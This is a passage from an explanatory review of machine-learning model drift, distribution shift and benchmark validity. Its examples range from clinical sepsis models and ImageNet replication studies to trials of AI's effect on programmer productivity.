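The 91% figure is not an estimate of how many deployed models degrade, because the datasets were not a sample of systems in use, most came from two fields, and nobody updated the simulated models after release. The study is good evidence that ordinary models can lose performance either gradually or suddenly, including on data that look stable.

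Such percentages depend strongly on the definition used, as a later study shows. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, examined 242 medical outcomes, such as new diagnoses and abnormal laboratory results, in insurance records from 2015 to 2020. For each outcome and year, they trained one model on that year's data and another on the previous year's, then tested both on data from the later year. They counted a shift only if the newer model's advantage was statistically significant and exceeded a set minimum. Like Iovine and colleagues' ratio, this comparison does not count a model as ageing when the later data are simply harder to predict.

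Of 1,010 such tests, 9.7% showed a shift across the whole population. When Ji and colleagues searched the same records for a subgroup in which the older model did worse, they found one in 93.0% of the tests. Population-wide shifts were rare partly because the older model was only a year out of date. The subgroup figure is high partly because an algorithm looked for patients on whom the older model had done badly, although the researchers then confirmed the difference on separate data. The algorithm could also use the outcome to define a subgroup, such as people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer. A hospital could not identify such a group at the time of prediction.

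### Which measures fall first

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four prediction systems in clinical use at a large health care organization for 18 to 24 months and found that calibration worsened first. The systems predicted patients' deterioration, sepsis, a diagnosis and outcomes after a scan. The organization left the models and their alarm thresholds unchanged throughout.

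Kopanitsa measured calibration mainly by its slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks set too high and low ones too low. For the deterioration model, the slope was 1.01 in validation, 0.88 in the first six months of use and 0.71 after that. Its AUROC over the same periods was 0.82, 0.81 and 0.78. The sepsis model's slope and AUROC fell in almost the same way.

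These results would be important if they were reliable, but outsiders can't check the figures because the data are restricted and the systems anonymous. The margins of error are also odd. More predictions should normally give a narrower interval, but in the later period the AUROC interval is four points wide both for the deterioration model, which made 1.24 million predictions in all, and for the scan model, which made 68,000. Kopanitsa describes the paper as a conceptual and methodological contribution, not a definitive evaluation of particular systems.

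The design also can't show how much of the fall in the first six months was drift, because the validation scores came from tests before release, which may have been too favourable. Later, staff reacting to the alerts may have changed the outcomes. Not all four systems followed the stated order. The scan model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 in the first six months, while its calibration slope was still 0.95, with an interval that included 1. The paper gives some support to the idea that calibration is fragile, but the claim shouldn't rest on it.

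The other studies allow a rough comparison.

| Study | Status of the model | AUROC | Predicted against observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolla and colleagues | In service from 2019, scores recomputed | Stable over four years | From about right to 25% too high |
| Williams and colleagues | Replayed | From 0.860 to an average of 0.875 over six years | Calibration error from 0.012 to an average of 0.047 |
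| Lam and colleagues | Replayed | 0.014 lower after eight years | From about right to 27% too high |
| Zhao and colleagues | Replayed | 0.027 lower with training data nine years older | Not reported over time |
| Jadoon and colleagues | Replayed | 0.035 lower over one year | Not reported over time |
| Kopanitsa | In service | 0.02 to 0.07 lower within two years | Slope from about 1 to between 0.69 and 0.89 |

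In the first three studies, calibration clearly worsened while AUROC held steady or fell only slightly. A change in the base rate alone can produce this result, as with the hypothetical screening model. Most of these outcomes became rarer or more common during the study, so the result is unsurprising. Few of the studies publish both measures for every period, so they are less informative about the exact order in which the changes occurred.

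AUROC does not always fall last. For some of Zhou and colleagues' lung cancer models, it fell abruptly when the registry removed fields they relied on. Performance also declines at rates that vary too much to support a general rule about how long a model lasts. The insurance model lost more AUROC in one year than the Hong Kong models did when trained on data nine years older. The veterans' score showed no significant change for two years, but the share of its flags that were correct dropped in the third.

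## How models fare on new populations

Several things change at once when a model moves to a new hospital, so it is hard to tell why it does worse there. The cause is easier to isolate in image classification, because researchers can try to rebuild a test set while changing only the individual images. When a group at Berkeley tried this, every model they tested lost accuracy.

### Two test sets, built again

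Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, chose two benchmarks that researchers had been competing on for almost ten years. The task in CIFAR-10 is to sort tiny colour images into ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and in ImageNet it is to sort photographs into 1,000.

The researchers took new candidate images from the original sources. For CIFAR-10, this was the large collection of small images that its creators had used. For ImageNet, it was the photo site Flickr, limited to pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, because cars and mobile phones had changed a lot since then and newer pictures of them would have added drift to the test. People then discarded the candidates that didn't show the right thing. Two of the researchers did this for CIFAR-10, as students had for the original dataset. For ImageNet, the team paid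 online workers, who saw 48 candidates at a time and picked out those that belonged to a given class. The new test sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. With five guesses allowed per photograph, the best ImageNet model dropped from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to roughly five years of progress.

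Overfitting to the old test images was the obvious suspect. Researchers had spent years tuning models and keeping whatever scored best on those images, which inflates the winners' scores. To check this, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S and S′ be the old and new test sets, and D and D′ the distributions they come from. Then

$$\mathrm{acc}(S)-\mathrm{acc}(S') = \underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(S)-\mathrm{acc}(D)}_{\text{overfitting to the test}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(D)-\mathrm{acc}(D')}_{\text{distribution shift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(D')-\mathrm{acc}(S')}_{\text{sampling luck}}.$$

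Luck is too small to matter. With 10,000 images, even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most two points either side. Overfitting should have hurt the newer models most, since they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, and their gains on the old test should have shrunk on the new one. The gains grew instead. The accuracies, in percent, closely followed two straight lines:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.69\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \ \ (\text{CIFAR-10}), \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2 \ \ (\text{ImageNet}).$$

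Each extra point on the old test therefore went with 1.69 or 1.11 extra points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that distribution shift was the main cause. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. Testing for that would require images that the benchmarks' creators had sampled at the start and kept hidden.

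### Harder images

The best clue to how the new images may have differed from the originals was the share of workers who selected each photograph as an example of its class. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same candidates, all with correct labels. Models scored 2 points higher than on the original test when the average selection rate was 93%, 3 points lower when it was 85%, and 12 points lower when it was 73%. Photographs that fewer workers selected were evidently harder for the models to classify.

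The headline results come from the version whose photographs workers had selected 73% of the time. The same workers had selected the original photographs 71% of the time, so the two sets should have been about equally hard, but models scored 11.7 points lower on the new one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained most of the drop in 2020, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Only about ten workers judged each candidate, so a mediocre photograph could get seven or eight votes by luck. Flickr searches return many mediocre photographs, and enough of them got through to make the new set harder than its measured selection rate implied. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

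On this account, most of the ImageNet drop was covariate shift of the kind in the hypothetical referral clinic, where borderline moles were more common. Researchers with full documentation tried carefully to reproduce a distribution, missed it by an amount they couldn't see, and model accuracy fell 11 to 14 points. That is hardly reassuring for a model moved to a new hospital, since nobody takes that much care to match the new hospital to the old one.

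### Why the accuracies fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

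$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

Now apply the inverse of Φ to both accuracies, which puts them on what statisticians call the probit scale. The skill s appears in both, and eliminating it leaves a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}) + v, \qquad u=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}},\quad v=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}},$$

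where 1 marks the old test and 2 the new. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, then u = 1 and every model moves down the probit scale by the same distance. The last column of this table, calculated from the published accuracies, gives that distance.

| Model | Old test | New test | Points lost | Distance on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
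| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, the best model lost less than a quarter as many percentage points as the oldest method, but both fell by the same amount on the probit scale. A model near 100% accuracy has few points to lose, so a uniform increase in difficulty lowers its accuracy less. The probit figures therefore don't support Recht and colleagues' interpretation of the steep slope as a sign that better models are more robust. They do support the case against overfitting on CIFAR-10, because the newest model's probit drop was no larger than the oldest's. On ImageNet, the probit drop grows slightly with accuracy, but even if overfitting caused all of that growth,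 it would explain only about 1.5 of the 10.7 points the best model lost.

Recht and colleagues stress that the difficulty model is an illustration. It assumes that images hard for one classifier are hard for all of them, which is plausible for new photographs of the same kind of thing but may not hold when a new population removes a pattern that some models rely on and others don't.

### A guarantee and a regularity

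There is a general guarantee about accuracy on new data, which needs no assumption about difficulty:

$$|\mathrm{acc}(D) - \mathrm{acc}(D')| \le d(D,D').$$

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of the same event. Accuracy is the probability of the event that the model answers correctly, so it can't change by more than d.

The bound holds for every model, including the one that loses the most accuracy in the shift, so it is weak for any particular model. Some ImageNet models lost about 14 points, so d must be at least about 0.14. Even at that value, the bound allows a model with 80% accuracy on the old test to score anywhere from 66% to 94% on the new one, while the line predicts 68.6%. It also allows a model with 70% on the old test to beat the 80% model on the new test, which hardly ever happened between models that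 far apart. For many practical shifts, the bound allows almost any accuracy. For example, if a computer can tell from a scan which of two hospitals made it, d is close to 1. Theorists have tightened the bound by counting only events that a given family of models can pick out, but it still describes the worst case.

The line is more informative because it is an observed regularity, but that also means it can fail. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found similar lines for satellite images, photographs of wild animals and several other shifts. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image defects and for Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data. Models that scored almost equally on the familiar hospitals could differ widely on the new one, much like the retrained image classifiers that differed on blurred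 photographs.

Other models lie well above the line. OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned web images and not on ImageNet's labelled examples. It scored 76.2% on the old ImageNet test, the same as ResNet-101, a standard network. On the remade test, ResNet-101 scored 64.3%, almost exactly what the line predicts, and CLIP scored 70.1%. By contrast, Recht and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 model trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to its input still fell on the line.

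Accuracy on new data can even fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. Teney and colleagues showed this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), and they argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared too narrow a range of models. One would expect this inverse relation when the best score on familiar data depends on a pattern that the new population lacks, such as the surgical ink around skin lesions.

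### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes the record software used in many American hospitals, supplied a model that updates its estimate of each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used the first version, a logistic regression with fixed weights. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019.

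At an alert threshold of 6, the Epic Sepsis Model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had it. Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a team that wants to check many patients, according to a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cases, and it would not change the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

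Much of the dispute is about how to define sepsis and date its onset. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing records. Those records are an unreliable guide to who was ill because hospitals and departments bill differently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognize sepsis. It also used antibiotics as an input, so the score meant to alert doctors could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

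The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and did not count an alert as a success if it came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The hospital, the outcome definition and the timing all differ between the 0.63 result and the 0.76–0.83 results. The comparison is therefore poor evidence of how much accuracy a model loses when it moves to a new hospital, though it is good evidence that this model was of little use at Michigan.

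### The same formula in nine hospitals

A follow-up study compared nine hospitals in one network, covering more than 800,000 stays. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of stays) and 0.72 at the two with the least (4.0% and 4.8%).

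A higher base rate can't lower AUROC by itself. The likelier reason is that the patients without sepsis were different. AUROC compares each septic patient with each patient who is not septic, so it is a weighted average over the kinds of non-septic patient in the data:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{AUROC}_k,$$

where w_k is the share of non-septic patients who belong to group k. Suppose a model ranks a septic patient above a plainly well one 98% of the time, but above a seriously ill one without sepsis only 70% of the time. If nine in ten non-septic patients are well, its AUROC is 0.95. If half of them are, it is 0.84, and if none are, it is 0.70. A cancer centre has few plainly well patients. The model can score much lower there although it handles each kind of patient exactly as before.

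Patel and colleagues combined the nine hospitals with two studies from Michigan and got an average AUROC of 0.65 for the first version, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. That interval applies to the average and is much too narrow to predict the AUROC at another hospital, because the 11 results differ far more than chance would explain. A rough calculation from their spread gives a range of 0.50 to 0.80 for the next hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of this version with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

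The meta-analysis covers 22 studies of Epic's tools. For five of them it gives a pooled result to set against the company's own:

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

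Large losses are therefore common but not inevitable. Geography seems to matter less than the kind of patient. The readmission model scored 0.69 at a Swiss hospital, close to the 0.72 to 0.76 it scored at three hospitals around Duke University in North Carolina. Among 467 patients at Duke who were receiving antibiotics outside hospital, it scored 0.51, barely better than guessing. The end-of-life tool scored 0.71 and 0.73 in two studies that included only cancer patients, and 0.82 in the third study, which covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older. Similar patients are harder to rank than varied ones, so part of the apparent loss comes from the researchers' choice of patients.

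### Sepsis Watch, and a fairer comparison

Duke's own sepsis model appears to have performed much better on a new population. Sepsis Watch is a recurrent neural network trained on patients at Duke University Hospital in 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits in 2020 and 2021 to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, even though the new data came from a different state and type of hospital and were collected during a pandemic.

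Sepsis Watch and Epic's model were tested under different conditions, so the results don't establish that Sepsis Watch is more robust. The Ohio study tested Sepsis Watch on a new population but kept the definition of sepsis from the original Duke study, *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*: at least two signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture and a sign of organ damage. It followed everyone who came to an emergency department, for at most 36 hours, and 96.6% of those visits involved no sepsis in that time. Many such visitors are plainly not septic. Michigan's patients were ill enough to be in a hospital bed, and some developed sepsis days into their stay.

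Epic's second version shows how much these choices can matter. Epic released it in 2022, replacing the regression with boosted trees, adopting a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and training the model further on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 visits, including emergency visits, in four health systems, and ran the first version silently alongside it. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. The old version had scored 0.63 at Michigan in 2018–19, but at one site in this study it reached the top of Epic's claimed range.

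| Study | Patients | Definition of sepsis | Trained further on local data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1 at Michigan | Admitted to hospital | Different from training | No | 0.63 |
| Epic version 2 in four systems | Emergency and admitted | As in training | Yes | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sepsis Watch in Ohio | Emergency arrivals, first 36 hours | As in training | No | 0.91–0.96 |

Among the four systems, the new version did better where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department. That share was 39% at Michigan, where AUROC was 0.82, 60% at a site where it was 0.92, and 72% at another where it was 0.90. For their main figures, Wong and colleagues scored each visit once. When they instead scored every 15-minute prediction over the whole stay, AUROC at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta fell from 0.90 to 0.76 for the same model and patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction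 Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), another study of version 2, reports that discrimination also varied considerably with the definition of sepsis.

Local training may have helped, but the four-system study can't show that it did, because the type of model, the outcome and the training data all changed between versions, and every site had adapted the new model before the test. The extra training didn't make scores comparable across hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set its alarm at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who met the criteria within the first hour before a routine blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model then. This exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

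Differences in patients, definitions and scoring rules could account for a large part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.96, so the gap doesn't measure how well the two models transfer to new populations. These differences probably don't account for all of it, since the first Epic model also did worse than Epic's other model on the same visits. It is also unclear how Sepsis Watch's results elsewhere compare with its results at Duke. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a preprint, gives AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.943 for two groups of Duke patients in one place and 0.83 as the original figure in another. The four Ohio departments belong to a single health system in one region, so their close agreement is less impressive than agreement among four unrelated hospitals would be.

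The two newer models appear to differ less in the share of their alarms that are correct than in AUROC. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 16% to 24% of Sepsis Watch's alarms were correct in Ohio, compared with 13% to 26% for Epic's second version, although the two studies counted alarms differently. The Ohio department with the highest AUROC, 0.960, had the lowest share of correct alarms.

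### Do rankings carry over?

Models may keep their ranking on a new population even if their accuracy changes, and someone choosing between two models only needs to know which will be better. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) argue in *ImageNot* that a benchmark should be judged by its rankings. In their thought experiment, two copies of a benchmark have different shares of their labels replaced with random ones. The models' accuracy will differ between the copies, but their order will be the same.

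Salaudeen and Hardt then built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. It has 1,000 classes, none of them in ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. ImageNet's creators had people check the images, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt took pictures from the web and had a language model match captions to class definitions. Many labels are wrong as a result, and the best model reached only about 50% accuracy, compared with around 85% on ImageNet.

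Salaudeen and Hardt compared how well-known designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), ranked on ImageNot and on ImageNet. They trained each design from scratch on ImageNot's own training images. The order was the same on both datasets, and the size of each improvement over AlexNet was similar. A researcher who knows the expected order might keep adjusting a model until its rank matches, so Salaudeen and Hardt decided in advance to give every design the same few settings to tune and the same number of training runs. This made the result more credible, though some designs may not have reached their best performance.

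Recht and colleagues tested finished models on new images in their remade ImageNet test. For ImageNot, Salaudeen and Hardt instead trained each design again on new data and tested it on more data from the same source, so no model faced a distribution shift. Their result shows that designs that learned better from one set of images also learned better from another, but not that the best finished model in one place will be the best in the next. The designs also span a decade of rapid progress, and a ranking is more likely to hold when the models differ widely in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the two leading designs swapped places, though the difference was within the margin of error.

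Platte, Thomanek and colleagues found much less stable rankings in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (September 2026). They trained neural networks to locate a person in an old silver mine from a smartphone's magnetic sensor. Ore in the rock distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each stretch of tunnel. The networks had to choose among 95 classes, most of them a stretch of tunnel combined with a walking direction. The researchers scored them by precision, the share of predictions for a class that are correct, averaged over all the classes.

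They trained 112 configurations with different inputs and settings, using three ways of splitting the data. Median precision was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on a phone that had contributed no training data, and 0.532 on a person who had contributed none. The last test also used a phone that was absent from the training data, so the drop to 0.532 can't be attributed to the new person alone.

Leakage accounted for some of the 0.992, as it did with the truck drivers. The networks took in the signal in overlapping windows of up to 700 measurements, or about 14 seconds. When each 700-measurement window starts one measurement after the previous one, neighbouring windows share 99.86% of their measurements.

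The random split was also nearly useless for choosing a configuration. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones, −1 for reversed ones) between scores on the random split and scores on the other two tests was 0.33 for a new phone and 0.30 for a new person. This weak agreement came from 16 configurations whose only input was the overall strength of the field and which failed under every split; without them, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65, so those that scored higher on it tended to do worse on new phones and people. These 83 scores were all within five points of perfect, however, so their order reflects very small differences.

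One cause was that some configurations also received the phone's tilt and heading, which helped only on familiar recordings. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a second mine, adding these angles to the three components of the magnetic field raised median precision by 0.010 on the random split but lowered precision by 0.202 on a new phone and by 0.174 on a new person. This is probably because the angles reflect how one person carried one phone on a particular walk, which identifies the recording better than the place.

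The two harder tests ranked the configurations similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.89, or 0.82 without the failed configurations. A trial on a new phone was therefore a good guide to which configuration would work for a new person. Some of this agreement is expected because both tests involved an unfamiliar phone.

Like ImageNot, the sensor study trained each configuration afresh for every split, so its correlations also compare methods rather than finished models. ImageNot's rankings held when training and test data came from the same new source. The sensor rankings did not hold in the study's harder tests, which used phones or people missing from the training data. Rankings of finished models held on the remade ImageNet test, where the new images were mostly harder examples of the same things, but were much less reliable on Camelyon17, where the new hospital's slides looked different.

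A hospital choosing between Sepsis Watch and the second version of Epic's model faces a situation closer to the sensor study's than to ImageNot's, because both models learned at least partly from other hospitals' patients. The published AUROCs can't settle the choice because the two models were tested in different ways on different patients. Valan and colleagues could not compare the models because they did not have access to Epic's. The hospital would need to run both on its own past patients, using the same definition of sepsis and the same way of counting alarms.

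## When the purpose changes, or predictions change the outcome

A hospital can test two sepsis models on its own past patients to learn which one better predicts the cases recorded as sepsis. This test doesn't show whether the records capture the illness doctors want to treat early. The billing data behind Epic's first model captured it poorly. The test also doesn't show whether patients will do better once doctors see the alarms. A model can fail in either way even if new patients look exactly like the old ones.

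### From a score to a claim

The term "construct validity", for the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to, comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as intelligence directly and have to infer them from answers to test questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply it to machine learning. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws, so the same benchmark can support one claim and fail to support another. They write the reasoning as

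$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, I is the intended inference, and A stands for the assumptions that connect them. More ambitious claims generally need more assumptions.

| Type of validity | Claim | Extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The model will do equally well on new cases from the same source | The test cases are independent of the model, come from one distribution and are numerous enough |
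| External | It will do equally well on related datasets | Scores stay similar when the data, problem or measure changes |
| Content | It is good at the general task | The problem, data and measure represent that task |
| Consequential | It will be useful in an application | The measure reflects real costs and benefits, and the test resembles the application |
| Auxiliary | Nobody could do much better | The models were varied enough, and the data include every relevant input |

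Random splits, remade test sets and new hospitals all concern internal and external validity. ImageNet has a problem with content validity. Each photograph has one official label, although about a fifth could plausibly have several. When a model is allowed five guesses, it gets full marks for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer by answering "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan". If the dog is sitting in a street, a model that answers with two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets no marks.

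Consequential validity matters most to someone deciding whether to use a model. In 2023, GraphCast beat the leading European physics-based model on several of the main measures in WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider whether an energy company could therefore rely on GraphCast to plan its backup power. A standard error score gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates of sunshine, but an overestimate leads the company to schedule too little backup and risk a blackout, while an underestimate leaves it with spare power.

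Suppose that overestimating solar output costs the company €5 per megawatt and underestimating it costs €1. Forecast A is 10 megawatts too high half the time and 10 too low the other half. Forecast B is exactly right half the time and 24 too low the other half. A has the smaller average error, 10 megawatts against 12, but costs an average of €30 an hour against B's €12. If the company knew how A's errors were spread, it could plan for 10 megawatts less than A predicts and reduce the average cost to €10 an hour. That requires an estimate of uncertainty, which GraphCast doesn't provide but newer AI systems such as GenCast do.

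WeatherBench also gives the models data that meteorologists have cleaned up after the event, while a forecaster has to use the data available at the time. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that a high rank is useful evidence but not a sufficient reason to adopt a model. They add that users can write their own measures for WeatherBench, so much of the problem lies in how people use the benchmark.

Low scores can also mislead, by making people's lives seem less predictable than they are. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used 15 years of survey data on about 4,200 American families to predict how the children and their households were doing when the children were 15. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. But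 the survey had nearly 13,000 variables, about three for every family, so a better model might have needed data on many more families. The survey also missed things that mattered. In later interviews, researchers learned that one girl with better grades than predicted had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey had not covered. Other researchers, predicting the hourly wages of people in their forties, reached 0.53 on the same scale. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions of such events will probably be poor, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

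A measure can also become less valid because people have something to gain from it (Goodhart's law). Udell gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran their full emissions controls only when the software detected a laboratory test. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. A hospital that has to reduce readmissions can hold returning patients "under observation" instead of admitting them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, notes that competition can distort benchmarks in the same way, as researchers build models that exploit quirks of the test data. But Recht and colleagues found little sign of this in their remade ImageNet test.

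### Benchmark scores against results in use

Benchmarks for general-purpose AI mostly consist of self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. People who use the models have to explain what they want, check the answer and fit it into other work. Several studies have measured how much difference this makes.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. For each task, they were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI. When allowed, they usually used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected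 AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

Leading models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Those scores are compatible with the trial's result, because the trial measured how long experts took to finish work to a high standard in projects that averaged over a million lines of code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or to programmers working with unfamiliar code, where AI may well have saved time.

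In March 2026, METR published a more direct check on the benchmark. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. The solutions came from 2024 and 2025 models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers would have accepted only about a third to a half as many solutions as passed the automatic tests. METR also mixed in unlabeled human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this, the models' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their benchmark score on average. The 68% is based on only 47 solutions, so the true figure could be between about 55% and 81%, but even at 55% the gap would be roughly 17 points.

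Some of the rejected code only broke a project's style rules, but some did not fix the problem. The models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what they could do with better instructions. Benchmarks can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests from real projects often check for one particular change and may reject other correct solutions. METR's maintainers found this in only 1 of the 27 tasks they checked.

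People's difficulty in using a model can matter more than the quality of its answers. In a 2025 trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, 1,298 people in Britain tried to work out what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a control group without them. The models had the medical knowledge, but testing them alone did not measure whether people could get it from them.

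For programmers, newer models seem to have closed much of the gap. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with the latest tools. METR estimated in February 2026 that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and that 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%. The true saving is probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. As the tools improved, the trial's tasks therefore became less representative of the programmers' work. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from working without AI.

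METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task, speeding up a model-training script. In this November 2026 pilot, people with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight. That is good evidence that the newer model helps more on this one task, but the pilot had no group working without AI. Asking people how much AI helps is unreliable. The typical respondent to a May 2026 METR survey reported working three times as fast with AI, but the programmers in the first trial had been wrong even about whether AI sped them up.

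AI tools can also make programmers more productive without raising software output by as much. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found this in records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. When firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for revision.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has tested whether models could do its own work. In the October 2026 set-up, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and data tools (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each had roughly the background information a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements for its staff.

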